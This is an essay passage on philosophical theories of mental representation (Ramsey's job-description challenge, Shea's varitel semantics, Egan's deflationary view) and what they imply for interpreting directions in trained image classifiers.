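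Many philosophers reject Stich's theory of how content works. If selection or some causal relation fixes content, then content is no vaguer than other scientific properties and does not depend on who ascribes it. That may well save content for science, but then it is harder to claim that the theory vindicates common sense. If everyday ascriptions vary with the observer, as Stich held, a theory on which content doesn't vary has improved on the everyday notion. Defenders of the reductive view have to say that the theory corrects the everyday notion without changing the subject, as chemistry did with water.

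### Finding errors in trained networks

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between Steve, a philosopher, and John, an alignment researcher, applies these ideas to interpretability using the example of the horse and the cow at night. They argue that interpretability researchers mostly look for a vector that is active if and only if horses are present. If a network sometimes represents a cow as a horse, its true horse vector will fail that test. The vector will look "polysemantic", as if it had several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. John suggests that researchers would have to look not just at what the vector does but also at the pressures in training, to find out what it was optimised for. He does not claim that selected function is the right solution, only that it deals with misrepresentation, which purely correlational methods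 do not.

Steve points out a difficulty with language models. When a model writes that the earth is flat, we say it has made an error. But training rewarded the model for predicting the next piece of text, and "flat" may have been an excellent prediction. If so, the model made no error by the standard it was trained on. The sentence is false only in the way a sentence in Wikipedia can be false, because readers take it to be about the earth.

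Several readers who commented on the dialogue doubted that training gives parts of a network such definite functions. One restated Fodor's worry in terms of selection: if no cow at night ever came up, nothing selected against responding to one. The reader proposed asking instead whether the response will be selected against in future, but that doesn't help with a network whose training is over. Another reader noted that training acts on the output of the whole network, so a network could recognise horses perfectly by combining many detectors for things like "horse or night cow or submarine", none of which has the job of detecting horses. A third warned that the researcher's tool may find a vector that responds to raccoons when the network's real cat detector does not, or that later layers may correct the detector's mistakes.

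One commenter rejected selected function and proposed defining error by bad predictions instead. Suppose an observer's horse neuron responds to a cow at night, and someone is about to switch on a flashlight. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the neuron means. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light reveals a cow, the observer was objectively wrong. On this account, error doesn't depend on how the neuron came about, so Swampman can make mistakes too. The commenter also wanted perceptions to count as right or wrong even when they don't affect survival, such as when someone mistakes a comet for a star.

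An advantage of this proposal is that researchers could test it on a finished network. It is incomplete as a reduction, because an expectation of brown fur already has content, and we would need to know what makes it about fur. It also applies only to networks that make suitable predictions. A classifier predicts nothing about flashlights, and a language model's predictions are about text. John mentions a better case, a network that removes noise from images. Given a dark, grainy picture of a cow, it might fill in a mane and a long, narrow face. The result would be wrong about the animal, and researchers could suppress the horse vector and run the network again to check whether that vector was responsible.

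Another commenter suggested building networks in which the right answer is known in advance. Researchers could train a small model on a noisy signal and reward it for raising too many alarms rather than too few, so that training favors an imperfect detector. They could then check whether their methods lead them to identify the detector and its false alarms, or to mistake it for a detector of some odd mixture of things.

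## Representation as a scientific posit with its own job

Reductive accounts begin with the familiar fact that thoughts are about things, and look for the causes or functions that this consists in. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, began instead with the science, treating mental representation as an assumption that theorists make to explain something. Everyday psychology, computational psychology, neuroscience and research on neural networks use it to explain different things, so it would be naive to expect them to share one notion. Cummins therefore asked what representation must be for one particular kind of theory to explain anything. He compared this to asking what space would have to be (a substance, a property or a relation) for general relativity to be true and explanatory.

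Scientists still have to find out which states represent things, for example symbols in a data structure or the activation levels of many units. Philosophers ask what it is for any such state to represent something. Until someone answers that question, scientists are using the notion of content without an explanation of it. Cummins, following Dennett, calls this an explanatory loan, and thinks that if nobody can supply the explanation, the theory is to that extent ill founded.

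An account of representation need not explain what people believe. A program that analyses the grammar of sentences builds data structures that represent phrases, but nobody would call these structures beliefs. There can also be knowledge, in a sense, without representation. Cummins imagines giving a visitor directions to his house, such as to turn left down the alley where a blue van is parked after five. A machine that followed the directions would reach the house, so in a sense it would know where Cummins lives, although nothing in it represents the location of the house. So one could explain how a classifier works by saying that a direction in its activations represents horses, without claiming that the classifier believes anything.

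### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, applied this method and reached a less comfortable result. The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, raises the possibility that a theory's notion of representation explains nothing. Ramsey compares such a notion to the celestial spheres. Ptolemy needed solid spheres to keep the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns, the stars could have been points in empty space, but he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have done much the same by carrying representations over from theories about symbols into theories about neurons and networks.

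They could do so because they use "representation" very loosely. If any inner state that responds to an input and helps cause an output is a representation, even a purely mechanical theory of the mind is a representational theory. The claim that minds work by representing things would then rule out almost nothing.

Ramsey therefore asks theorists who say that a brain or network contains a representation to give a job description for it, saying what it does there that makes it a representation. Biologists had a rough job description for genes before they knew which molecules did the job, so they could look for molecules that fitted it. If a biologist calls a structure in a cell a pump and explains that it absorbs a certain chemical, the explanation describes a sponge rather than a pump, because pumps move things from one place to another.

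A theory of representation has to explain how a state is used as a representation, as well as what gives it its content. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on where magnetic north is, but it serves as a representation because someone reads it to find their way. A brain or a network has no one inside to read its states, so the theorist has to describe a similar kind of use that doesn't require a mind.

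Ramsey thinks a scientific notion of representation must keep something of the ordinary one, or there would be no point in calling the state a representation. But scientists can't import the ordinary notion whole, because it takes for granted a thinker who understands the sign. He thinks Millikan left this inner user unexplained, and that Dretske described a role so undemanding that a mere relay could fill it. Ramsey's test is whether describing a system as representing explains something, which he admits takes judgement to decide. Asking whether we *can* describe it that way doesn't help, since we can describe a rock as believing that it ought to sit still. Asking whether we *must* doesn't help either, since we could in principle describe anything in the terms of physics.

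### Why models pass and relays fail

Ramsey rejects the Standard Interpretation, on which computational symbols correspond to beliefs, but he thinks two other notions from computational psychology meet the challenge. One concerns inputs and outputs. Suppose a theory explains how people multiply by saying that part of the brain adds repeatedly. An adder takes in numbers and produces their sum, but a part of the brain can only take in and produce physical states. It can be an adder only if those states stand for numbers, so the explanation requires them to be representations.

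The other notion is a model. According to some theories, the brain solves a problem by building a model of the thing it has to deal with and working on the model. The parts of the model have to stand in for the parts of the thing, or working on the model would be pointless. Ramsey calls these stand-ins S-representations.

Ramsey thinks that receptors, states that respond reliably to some condition and pass the effect on, fail to do the job of a representation. He compares them with models by imagining driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One car has rods at its sides, and when a wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns the other way. Another has a rudder that moves along a groove shaped like the track, and the front wheels follow the rudder's angle. The groove stands in for the track, and the second car gets round because the groove and the track have the same shape. With a groove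 of the wrong shape, it would crash. In the first car, the rod's position does correlate with the nearness of the wall, but calling it a representation explains nothing beyond the fact that the wall pushes the rod and the rod turns the wheel.

By this standard, the horse direction as described so far is a receptor. Photographs of horses make it strong, and it raises the score for "horse". Ramsey also rejects the idea that a network's weights as a whole tacitly represent what it knows, which he thinks confuses representing something with being disposed to behave in certain ways. He thinks network theories of the mind may well be true, but that if they are, they have more in common with behaviourism than their authors think. If true, they would also suggest that there are no beliefs, since everyday psychology takes beliefs to represent things.

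### Poldrack's defence of trained networks

In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) accepts that a reliable response is not enough for representation. Beta cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, and few philosophers would say that they represent it in the way that brains represent things. But he argues that image classifiers have further properties that meet the challenge.

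Poldrack's main argument starts from a photograph of his cat wearing a hat. The photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey, so there are 256 to the power of about 1.5 million possible pictures of that size. No system could learn the right label for each one separately. Yet in 2019 a commercial classifier labelled this one "cat" with a probability of 99.5 per cent, although its training images almost certainly included no cat in a hat. The classifier only had to handle pictures that the physical world produces, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and its design suits that world. For example, it combines neighbouring pixels first, which works because the parts of an object are usually next to each other. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain states that reflect the structure of the world.

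There is good evidence that such networks have learned something that brains also use. When researchers trained networks only to label images, the early layers predicted activity in the early visual areas of monkeys, and later layers predicted activity in later areas. In a later experiment, researchers used a network to design images for particular neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, and these images made the neurons fire far more than any available natural image did.

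All this shows that the network's structure fits the world. But a shoe fits a foot without representing it, and Ramsey could say that the network's design only gives it useful dispositions. Showing that the network has something like the groove would require showing that it uses relations among its states to stand in for relations among things.

Poldrack next argues that representations can function when what they represent is absent. Researchers have stimulated neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and made it behave as if it saw something that was not there. Poldrack acknowledges the possible objection that the stimulation came from outside, but holds that the case still satisfies the usual definition. If so, the definition is too weak to answer Ramsey, because the first car will also turn if someone pushes in its rod by hand when there is no wall.

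Finally, Poldrack argues that networks can misrepresent. In a well-known case, altering a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice makes a network label it "gibbon". If the state behind that label means *gibbon*, the network is wrong, but if it means *gibbon or doctored panda*, the network is right. Poldrack says we can be certain that the network has made an error, because we know it was trained to reduce mistakes in labelling objects. This is plausible for the final label, but it doesn't yet tell us the content of the states in the middle layers, since nobody set a target for those.

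### Shea's varitel semantics

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a theory that also covers the middle layers. Shea leaves aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and starts with the simpler states that psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain how an animal finds its way or reaches for a cup. He gives almost no weight to intuitions about what these states mean. He defines some technical terms and tries to show that they pick out something real and useful, and he says that he is not analysing either the everyday or the scientific concept of representation.

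Content is useful if it lets us explain behaviour better than we could without it. A rat gets back to its food because it correctly represents where it is and where the food is, and when it goes wrong, a misrepresentation may explain why. Shea contrasts this with Ramsey's example of a rifle. The firing pin's movement correlates with the trigger finger's, as the designer intended, but saying that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger only repeats the causal explanation in other words. For the same reason, Shea denies that Dretske's magnetic bacteria represent anything.

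The theory has two main ingredients. The first is a task function, which is an outcome that the system in some sense has the job of producing. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if it meets two conditions:

1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions.
2. Natural selection, learning, or the contribution that F makes to the survival of S (if S is an organism) has stabilised the production of F. Alternatively, someone designed S to produce F.

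The first condition is robustness. If an experimenter shifts a target while a person is reaching for it, their hand changes course and still lands on the target, even when the person has not noticed the shift. A ball that constantly shook itself would also get to the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea does not count this as robust because the ball would not be responding to anything.

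The second condition is, roughly, that the system produces the outcome now partly because of what that outcome led to in the past. Shea's example is a mountain chickadee, a small bird that returns to food it has hidden. Finding hidden food kept this bird alive, taught it to look again, and helped its ancestors to reproduce, so all three processes have stabilised the outcome. He lists the processes separately because a general formula would also count outcomes that are not tasks, such as the leaking of a gas hose, which could continue because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it.

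The other ingredient is a relation between inner states and the world that the system can exploit. Shea describes two such relations, one of which is correlation. A state R carries information about a condition C if the probability of C given R, P(C|R), is higher or lower than P(C). This is a weaker requirement than in Dretske's early account, which required P(C|R) to be 1 and so left no room for error.

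The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states match relations among things in the world. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to become active together, and the rat uses this when it works out a route. For Shea, the correspondence gives the states content only because the rat's brain uses the relations among the cells in its calculations. Poldrack's argument about structure left out this use, which also makes place cells much like Ramsey's groove.

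Correlation and structural correspondence are both extremely common, so neither alone could settle a state's content. Any state correlates with countless conditions, and Shea selects among them by asking which correlations explain how the system performs its task functions. The system gets from input to outcome through a series of internal steps, which he calls an algorithm. A state represents condition C if its correlation with C plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system achieves its task by carrying out this algorithm. The role is mediated if the explanation also has to mention that C goes together with some further condition. The rule for structural correspondence has the same form.

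### A small classifier, step by step

In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs into folders, and 200 of every 1,000 photographs show a horse. In an early layer, a state M is usually strong when the picture shows a mane, and a state L is usually strong when it shows a long, narrow face. When M and L are both strong, the horse direction in a later layer becomes strong, and the photograph then goes into the "horse" folder. The training labels came from the photographers' notes on which animal was in front of the camera.

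The task function is to put photographs of horses in the "horse" folder. The outcome is robust if the network achieves it for foals and carthorses, from the front and the side, and in sunshine and fog. Training stabilised it by changing the weights to make the right answers more likely. Shea notes that people learn from money or praise as well as from food, and that we need not explain why a reward works to say which behaviour it stabilised. Likewise, we can say what training stabilised in the network without explaining why its builders wanted photographs of horses.

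The probability that a photograph shows a horse is 0.2 in general and 0.97 when the direction is strong. M raises the probability of a mane, and L raises the probability of a long face. The steps inside the network also match facts about the world. The direction depends on M and L, and it correlates with horses because animals with both a mane and a long face are usually horses. So M represents a mane, L represents a long face and the direction represents a horse. Although nobody trained the network to find manes, M represents them because of its place in a process that training stabilised as a whole.

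Now the network receives the photograph of the cow at night. A shadow on the cow's neck makes M strong, the angle of its head makes L strong, and the photograph goes into the "horse" folder. According to the theory, M has misrepresented a shadow as a mane, and this error has led to another. Shea thinks such patterns are a reason to treat representations as real parts of a system. If content were only a summary of overall behaviour, we could not readily explain why one error leads to others that make sense given the first. Researchers could test whether M represents manes by making it strong for photographs without manes. If it does, the network should start to mistake animals for horses or lions, but not for cars.

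The direction represents *horse* and not *horse or cow at night* because the presence of horses explains why training strengthened the response, much as on Millikan's account. Unlike Millikan's, Shea's theory does not require a separate part of the system that uses the representation, and it allows recent learning to play the role that evolution plays in other cases. A classifier assembled by accident would have no contents at first, but it could acquire them through training.

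### Real contents of several kinds

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, explains the sense in which such contents are real. A system's wiring diagram is true of it wherever the system is. Once the system is in an environment, its states also come to correlate with things outside it and affect them. If content consists in relations like these, the system has content whether or not anyone finds it helpful to say so. Shea is also a realist about the vehicles that carry content, since he requires inner states that we can identify without mentioning content and whose interactions carry out the steps of the algorithm.

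Shea is a pluralist about what gives a state its content. He describes two exploitable relations and four sources of task functions (selection, learning, survival and design), and any of the eight combinations is enough for content. He doesn't claim that a single property underlies them all, and he expects that the contents of beliefs and conscious states will need a different theory, or more than one. Content still doesn't depend on the researcher's aims, so if Shea is right, two people who study the same state for different purposes should find the same content.

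Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, objects that Shea's theory relies too heavily on success and failure. Cognitive scientists also want to explain why people have delusions, why they doodle, and why someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it is then more likely to write "lamp" in a list of furniture. It is hard to say what would count as success in these cases. Shea points out in response that effects like the last one depend on the vehicles, not on what they mean. He adds that explanations of success and failure help us work out what fixes content, and that we can then use the notion of content more widely. That order seems reasonable, but it assumes that a state keeps the content it acquired in performing a task when it later contributes to a doodle or a delusion, and Rupert doubts that Shea's way of classifying states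 allows this.

### The frog and the fly

Egan raised a more basic objection, that the theory does not deliver definite contents. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan 2020) uses an example popular among philosophers. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things and cause the frog to snap at them. In the frog's normal surroundings these things are mostly flies, which are food for frogs. Do the cells represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing? If the frog snaps at a black pellet flicked past it, the cells have misrepresented the pellet on the first two answers but not on the third.

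In his book, Shea chose *nutritious flying object* as what the cells represent. The cells' correlation with nutritious flying objects is enough to explain why evolution preserved the snapping, whereas an explanation based on their correlation with small dark things also needs the fact that such things in ponds tend to be nutritious.

Egan agrees that the correlations are objective, but thinks there are too many. The presence of a fly causes the cells to fire, and so does the presence of a nutritious flying object or a small dark moving thing. The frog exploits all three correlations equally. The explanation that mentions nutrition looks more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. We may well prefer simple and transparent explanations, but a naturalistic theory can't use our preference to decide what a frog's cells represent.

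Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, answers that the test concerns causes, not how easy an explanation is to follow. Suppose a rat set off from location L in a maze while a place cell was firing, found food, and so became more likely to take the same route again. The cell's firing correlates with the rat's being at L, but also with its being somewhere with a little black dot on the floor. The route led to the food because it started from L, not because of the dot. Likewise, the frog survived because it swallowed something nutritious, not because the thing was black. Shea compares this with weighing an object, where the scales tip because of its mass, even though its volume may correlate with its mass.

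This reply answers part of the objection. Egan's three causal statements are about what makes the cells fire. Shea is asking what made frogs keep the disposition to snap, and the three statements don't answer that equally well. Frogs would live if they caught only pale flies and starve if they caught only black pellets, whatever kind of explanation anyone prefers.

But content could instead be defined by what sets off the cells, not by what stabilised the behaviour. Egan mentions the philosopher Karen Neander's account, on which similar cells in toads represent a moving, wormlike stimulus. This describes what the cells respond to better than "toad food" does, since food that doesn't look like a worm leaves them inactive. Someone studying how the toad's visual system sorts stimuli has a good reason to prefer it. Shea ties content to what stabilised the behaviour because he wants contents that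 explain success and failure. Our interests therefore affect which definition we choose, but once we have chosen it, the causal facts determine what each state represents. That is a respectable position if the aim is to define a useful technical term, although it would not support a claim to have discovered what "about" has always meant.

Some indeterminacy also remains. Shea concedes that it may be unclear whether a fly or a flying nutritious object caused the frog's survival. He adds that a real signal early in the visual system usually serves several purposes, which would favour a content like *little black thing*. So *nutritious flying object* is a more secure answer for the simplified frog that philosophers discuss than for real frogs.

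Egan's other objection is that the theory would explain just as much without content. We can say that an inner state correlates with prey, that it causes the tongue to move, and that evolution preserved the arrangement because frogs got fed. Adding that the state represents prey is convenient shorthand. Shea replies that we can't tell from correlations alone which outcomes count as successes, and that we also need the history of stabilisation. Egan could include this history and still leave out the word "represents". In the book, Shea says that anyone who accepts all these facts has accepted everything he means by content, so only the label is in dispute. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, and in the later *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* she still holds that attributions of content depend partly on what theorists want to explain.

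Egan is right that we could state all the facts without the word "representation", but this does not show that we could drop the word without loss. Biologists could describe a kidney by listing what its cells do, and they would still lose something by dropping the word "kidney". If Shea's combination of features occurs often and lets us predict things such as how errors will spread, it deserves a name. Whether that name should be "representation" depends on how much of the ordinary notion we expect it to keep.

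The causal test can assign an unwelcome content to a trained network's direction. In the example above, the labellers had seen the animals, but in practice they have often seen only the photographs. Such labellers would also write "horse" under a photograph of a convincing plastic horse, as with the mules mentioned earlier, and training would strengthen the response just as much. In that case, the network's behaviour stabilised because the pictures looked like horses to the labellers. So the reasoning that gives the frog's cells the content *food* rather than *dark thing* gives this network's direction the content *picture that looks like a horse*. The network makes no mistake when it responds to a plastic horse, and even its response to the cow at night is a mistake only if the labellers would have seen that it was a cow.

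## The deflationary view: content as a gloss on computation

Shea and Egan disagree about the frog although they accept nearly all the same causal facts. Egan's theory, which she set out in 2014 and extended to beliefs and perception in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), is about what the word "represents" adds to such facts. She holds that inner states are real and that scientists can explain what these states do without mentioning content. On her view, "represents a fly" is a gloss, an informal description that connects the causal theory with the ability people wanted to understand.

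Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarizes the view in three claims. First, calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and the thing it is about. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Third, people attribute content to a state for some purpose.

### Marr's edge detector

Egan's main example comes from neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Light falling on the retina produces an array of brightness values. An animal must use these values to work out where one object ends and another begins.

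According to the theory, the visual system first smooths the array to remove small random fluctuations. It replaces each value with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian. The system then applies the Laplacian, which measures how fast the rate of change is changing. Along a single row, we can approximate the Laplacian by adding a value's two neighbours and subtracting twice the value. If I is the image and G the Gaussian, the whole filter computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where ∗ stands for the weighted averaging and ∇² for the Laplacian.

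In this invented row, brightness jumps from 10 to 50 between the fourth and fifth points, and the smoothing uses the weights ¼, ½ and ¼.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Laplacian | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row changes from positive to negative exactly where the brightness jumped. This change of sign is called a zero-crossing, and it marks a sharp change in the image. When sharp changes occur in the same place at several levels of smoothing, they usually correspond to something physical, such as the boundary of an object or a change in how a surface reflects light. Egan calls the resulting inner structure EDGE, in capitals, to name the vehicle without saying what it represents.

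Edges don't appear in the arithmetic. Given the same numbers, the filter would produce the same output in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently. To explain why this computation helps an animal to see, the theorist has to add facts about the animal's surroundings, chiefly that sharp changes at several scales tend to come from the boundaries and surfaces of things. Egan counts these facts as part of the "theory proper", along with the function computed, the steps that compute it and the structures involved. She thinks the theory proper is enough to explain how the animal sees what is where.

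People wanted to know how animals see the edges of things, but the theory is stated in terms of Laplacians and correlations. Saying that EDGE represents an edge shows that the theory answers their question. This gloss also helps readers keep track of what the system is doing at each stage, and it lets us sort the system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. In dim light, for example, a shadow might produce EDGE. The filter has done its usual calculation correctly, but the animal has failed to find a boundary, so we say that it misrepresented a shadow as an edge.

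### Mathematical and cognitive content

To say that an animal's visual system computes a Laplacian, a theorist has to map its physical states, such as the firing of cells, to numbers. The states mapped to the inputs must cause the state mapped to the right output. In an adder, for example, the states mapped to 2 and 3 cause the state mapped to 5. Egan calls the assigned numbers mathematical content. This kind of content belongs to the theory proper, because describing a mechanism as computing a function already treats its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers.

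The mathematical description shows what a mechanism has in common with others. In one theory of how people reach for objects, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to get the movement required. A sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure are relative to the home port can set a course for the treasure by the same subtraction. Mathematically, a probe that reads the horse direction computes the sum **v·a**, and it would do the same calculation on activations from a network that classified sounds.

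Cognitive content is whatever content suits the task, such as edges for vision, joint angles for reaching and horses for the classifier. Theorists can't assign it as they please. As Egan explains in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, interpreting a system's states as representing share prices would be justified only if the states tracked the market. The system must also use the states to help with the task. Several contents usually pass these tests, and Egan thinks that theorists choose among them according to their purpose. Someone studying the frog's role in the pond's ecosystem will choose *fly*, and someone studying how its visual system works may prefer *small dark moving thing*. Theorists don't choose *fly stage*, because they write in ordinary language, which has a word for flies.

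Egan illustrates the role of purpose with a story about a textbook. A mechanism called Visua responds to edges on Earth. An identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows, which helps the creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both markets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. The category is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but sales on Earth collapse because readers want to know how they see the things around them and now need an appendix to find out. The change made the gloss less useful but left the computational theory the same.

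### Why this is neither reduction nor fiction

Egan's account is not reductive, because she denies that any one causal or historical relation settles what a state is about. She does think science can explain how a creature's activity comes to be directed at the things around it, but this directedness has no definite content and can't be correct or incorrect until someone adds a gloss. In a passage of the book that Chirimuuta quotes in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Egan calls the combination of directedness and gloss a "reconstruction of intentionality", where "intentionality" means aboutness.

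Representations in the brain are also real, not fictional. Their vehicles are as real as genes, which biologists likewise pick out by what they do, ignoring some of their chemistry. The vehicles cause behaviour whether or not anyone interprets them, which fictional objects can't do. The correlations that support a gloss are real too. A gloss therefore differs from a metaphor replaceable by any other vivid image.

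The view makes it fairly easy for a network to have representations. According to Egan, a model of a network posits representations if it identifies patterns of activation that help produce the ability in question and assigns them contents in an appropriate gloss. The horse direction qualifies, although by Ramsey's standard it is a mere receptor. Ramsey would object that this explains representation away. Egan replies that successful reductions often give this impression. Biochemistry explained life without a vital force, and people who had expected one might have felt that life itself had disappeared. This is a good answer to the complaint that something is missing, but in giving it Egan concedes that calling the direction a representation adds nothing to the causal explanation.

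### What Egan says about belief

Egan treats everyday talk of belief similarly, comparing it to measurement. Saying that a room is at 20°C picks out its temperature by a place on a numerical scale, but doesn't imply that the room contains the number 20. In a passage quoted in Orlandi's (2026) book review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says the same of "She believes that it is raining". The sentence picks out a set of causes in the person, and we use the words "it is raining" to specify which set. It doesn't follow that anything in the person's head has the structure or meaning of a sentence.

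If so, everyday psychology makes few claims about the brain, and discoveries about the brain are unlikely to refute it. Fodor thought that everyday psychology could be true only if there were inner symbols. Networks don't obviously have any, and Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* accepts that this makes it harder to see how a network theory of the mind could vindicate everyday psychology. But such a theory could fail to vindicate everyday psychology without refuting it. Egan also thinks that people use everyday psychology to hold each other to standards of rationality as well as to predict behaviour, and that holding each other to these standards makes their behaviour more predictable.

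Egan nevertheless agrees with eliminativists such as Stich and Chomsky that a scientific explanation of our ability to represent things must eventually do without the terms "representation" and "content". Otherwise, it would presuppose what it was meant to explain. Chomsky concluded that talk of error and misrepresentation has no place in science. Egan agrees that such talk is not part of the theory proper, but thinks scientists need it to show that they have explained what they set out to explain.

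Orlandi finds the comparison with measurement incomplete. We can use Celsius and Fahrenheit interchangeably, but we can't replace "believes that it is raining" with a sentence on another scale. We also have to distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping so. And a realist will ask why "believes that it is raining" picks out the causes of carrying an umbrella and not the causes of uncontrollable laughter. The realist explains this by saying that the person has a representation of the fact that it is raining. Egan could answer that the phrase picks out those causes because we learned to apply it to people who had seen rain and were reaching for umbrellas. That answer seems adequate for rain, but it is harder to see how it would work for the belief that there is no largest prime number, which has no such typical cause or effect on behaviour.

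*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (*Manuscrito*, 2025) raises a related objection to Egan's comparison of mental content to temperature scales. Philosophers imagine a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks like water. Egan says we can pick out the same inner state in both by calling one a thought about water and the other a thought about "twater", just as 212 and 100 pick out the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. The review replies that 212°F and 100°C are the same property, whereas water and twater are different substances. This does not refute Egan, who was comparing the states in the two heads, not the liquids. But it shows that she assumes the twins' states are the same, which philosophers who sort mental states by the thinker's surroundings will not accept.

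### Whether the mathematics is a gloss too

Egan includes mathematical content in the theory proper, although she doubts that anyone could reduce it to something non-semantic. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, thinks the reduction is easy. Certain cells in the retina fire faster when the centre of their patch of the image is bright, and slower when the area around the centre is bright. When the whole patch is evenly lit, the two effects cancel. Such a cell therefore fires above its normal rate when an edge that is bright on its right side lies just left of the centre, and below that rate when the edge lies just right of the centre. Matthen defines a function whose value is 1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 in all others. We can state these conditions without using words like "means", check by experiment that the cell satisfies them, and explain how it does so from the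 way excitation and inhibition combine.

This explains why the mapping from firing rates to 1, −1 and 0 works, but it doesn't connect the cell to those particular numbers. The values 7, −7 and 0 would have worked as well. Egan's later comparison with measurement fits this, since a mass of seven grams has no special relation to the number seven either. But this makes it doubtful that mathematical content is content at all, a doubt Orlandi raises. Facchin (2024), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that the account of mathematical content fails tests any theory of content should pass, such as assigning definite contents.

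Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes an electronic component whose output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high, and low if both are low. If high voltage means "true", the component computes OR. If low voltage means "true", it computes AND, because the output is "true" only when both inputs are. Suppose the component is connected to a robot arm with two touch sensors. With one kind of wiring, the arm moves when either sensor is touched, and we explain this by saying that the component computes OR. With another, the arm moves only when both are touched, and we say that it computes AND. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the component computes. If that is right, and if content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

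Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that causal facts settle it. Once we know how the component responds to each voltage, and which voltages the sensors send, we know everything that explains the arm's movement. That seems right, but we can also explain the movement from those facts without using the words "OR" and "AND". The choice between those words looks much like the choice between *fly* and *small dark moving thing*. Egan had already conceded in 2014 that we assign mathematical content for a practical reason, to bring a mechanism under functions we understand. So the important boundary in her theory may be between causal organisation and all interpretation, whether in terms of numbers or of edges.

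### Whether vehicles can be real if content is pragmatic

Egan is a realist about vehicles, but Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that researchers use content to find them. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something they take to be represented, such as the start of a cue or a feature of a stimulus. They then revise their views of the signal, the content and the computation together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes rather than their rate, or a population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that placing content outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre. They expect Egan's position to collapse either into pragmatism about vehicles too or into realism about content. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, likewise argues that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific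 practice or turn into realism or eliminativism.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes the experimental variable from the content. The relation between a signal and a stimulus is causal and belongs to the theory proper. It helps determine which content a theorist may assign, but it is not the content. A provisional content can guide the search for a vehicle without being an essential property of that vehicle, just as a blue van that happens to be parked outside a house can help someone find the house. Egan had made a similar reply about place cells to the philosopher William Bechtel, who holds that neuroscientists aim to find out what such cells represent. She thinks they aim to find out what makes the cells fire and what the firing does, and that the theoretical work is finished once they know this.

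The reply works if researchers can confirm a vehicle independently of the variable they used to find it. A probe trained on the label "horse" gives one direction, and a probe trained on "horse or cow at night" would probably give a slightly different one. The probes alone don't show which direction the network uses. An intervention might, if moving the activations along one direction changes the output more cleanly than moving them along the other. If both directions do equally well, the choice of vehicle depends on the researcher's choice of label, and Mace and Roskies are right about that case.

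Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, offers a counterexample from work on how monkeys recognise faces. The neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. They found that the cells they studied all compute the same kind of function, a sum of products like **v·a**, but that some cells are tuned mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that because the mathematics is the same, the researchers distinguish the two types of cell by what they represent.

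One could object that the cells compute different functions because they multiply by different numbers. Heemskerk answers that we can learn nothing about face recognition from the numbers until we know which features of a face they correspond to. Egan can agree, since she includes correlations with the outside world in the theory proper. But there are many such correlations, and Heemskerk proposes a way to choose among them that does not depend on anyone's purposes. The content should include only what later parts of the brain can decode from the cell, not everything that an experimenter with better equipment could. This test excludes many of the correlations, and researchers can also apply it to a network. It would not exclude *horse or cow at night*, since the later layers receive the same signal from both animals.

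### Reasons and causes

Chirimuuta accepts most of what Egan says about science but resists the concession to eliminativism. Her objection uses the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between placing a belief among causes, by asking what produced it, and placing it among reasons, by asking what justifies it. Chirimuuta holds that an explanation must deal only in causes to count as scientific. If so, scientists could not have found relations of aboutness by their method even if such relations exist, so they have not discovered that there are none. The absence of content from the theory proper is then no evidence against content in the everyday practice of giving and asking for reasons.

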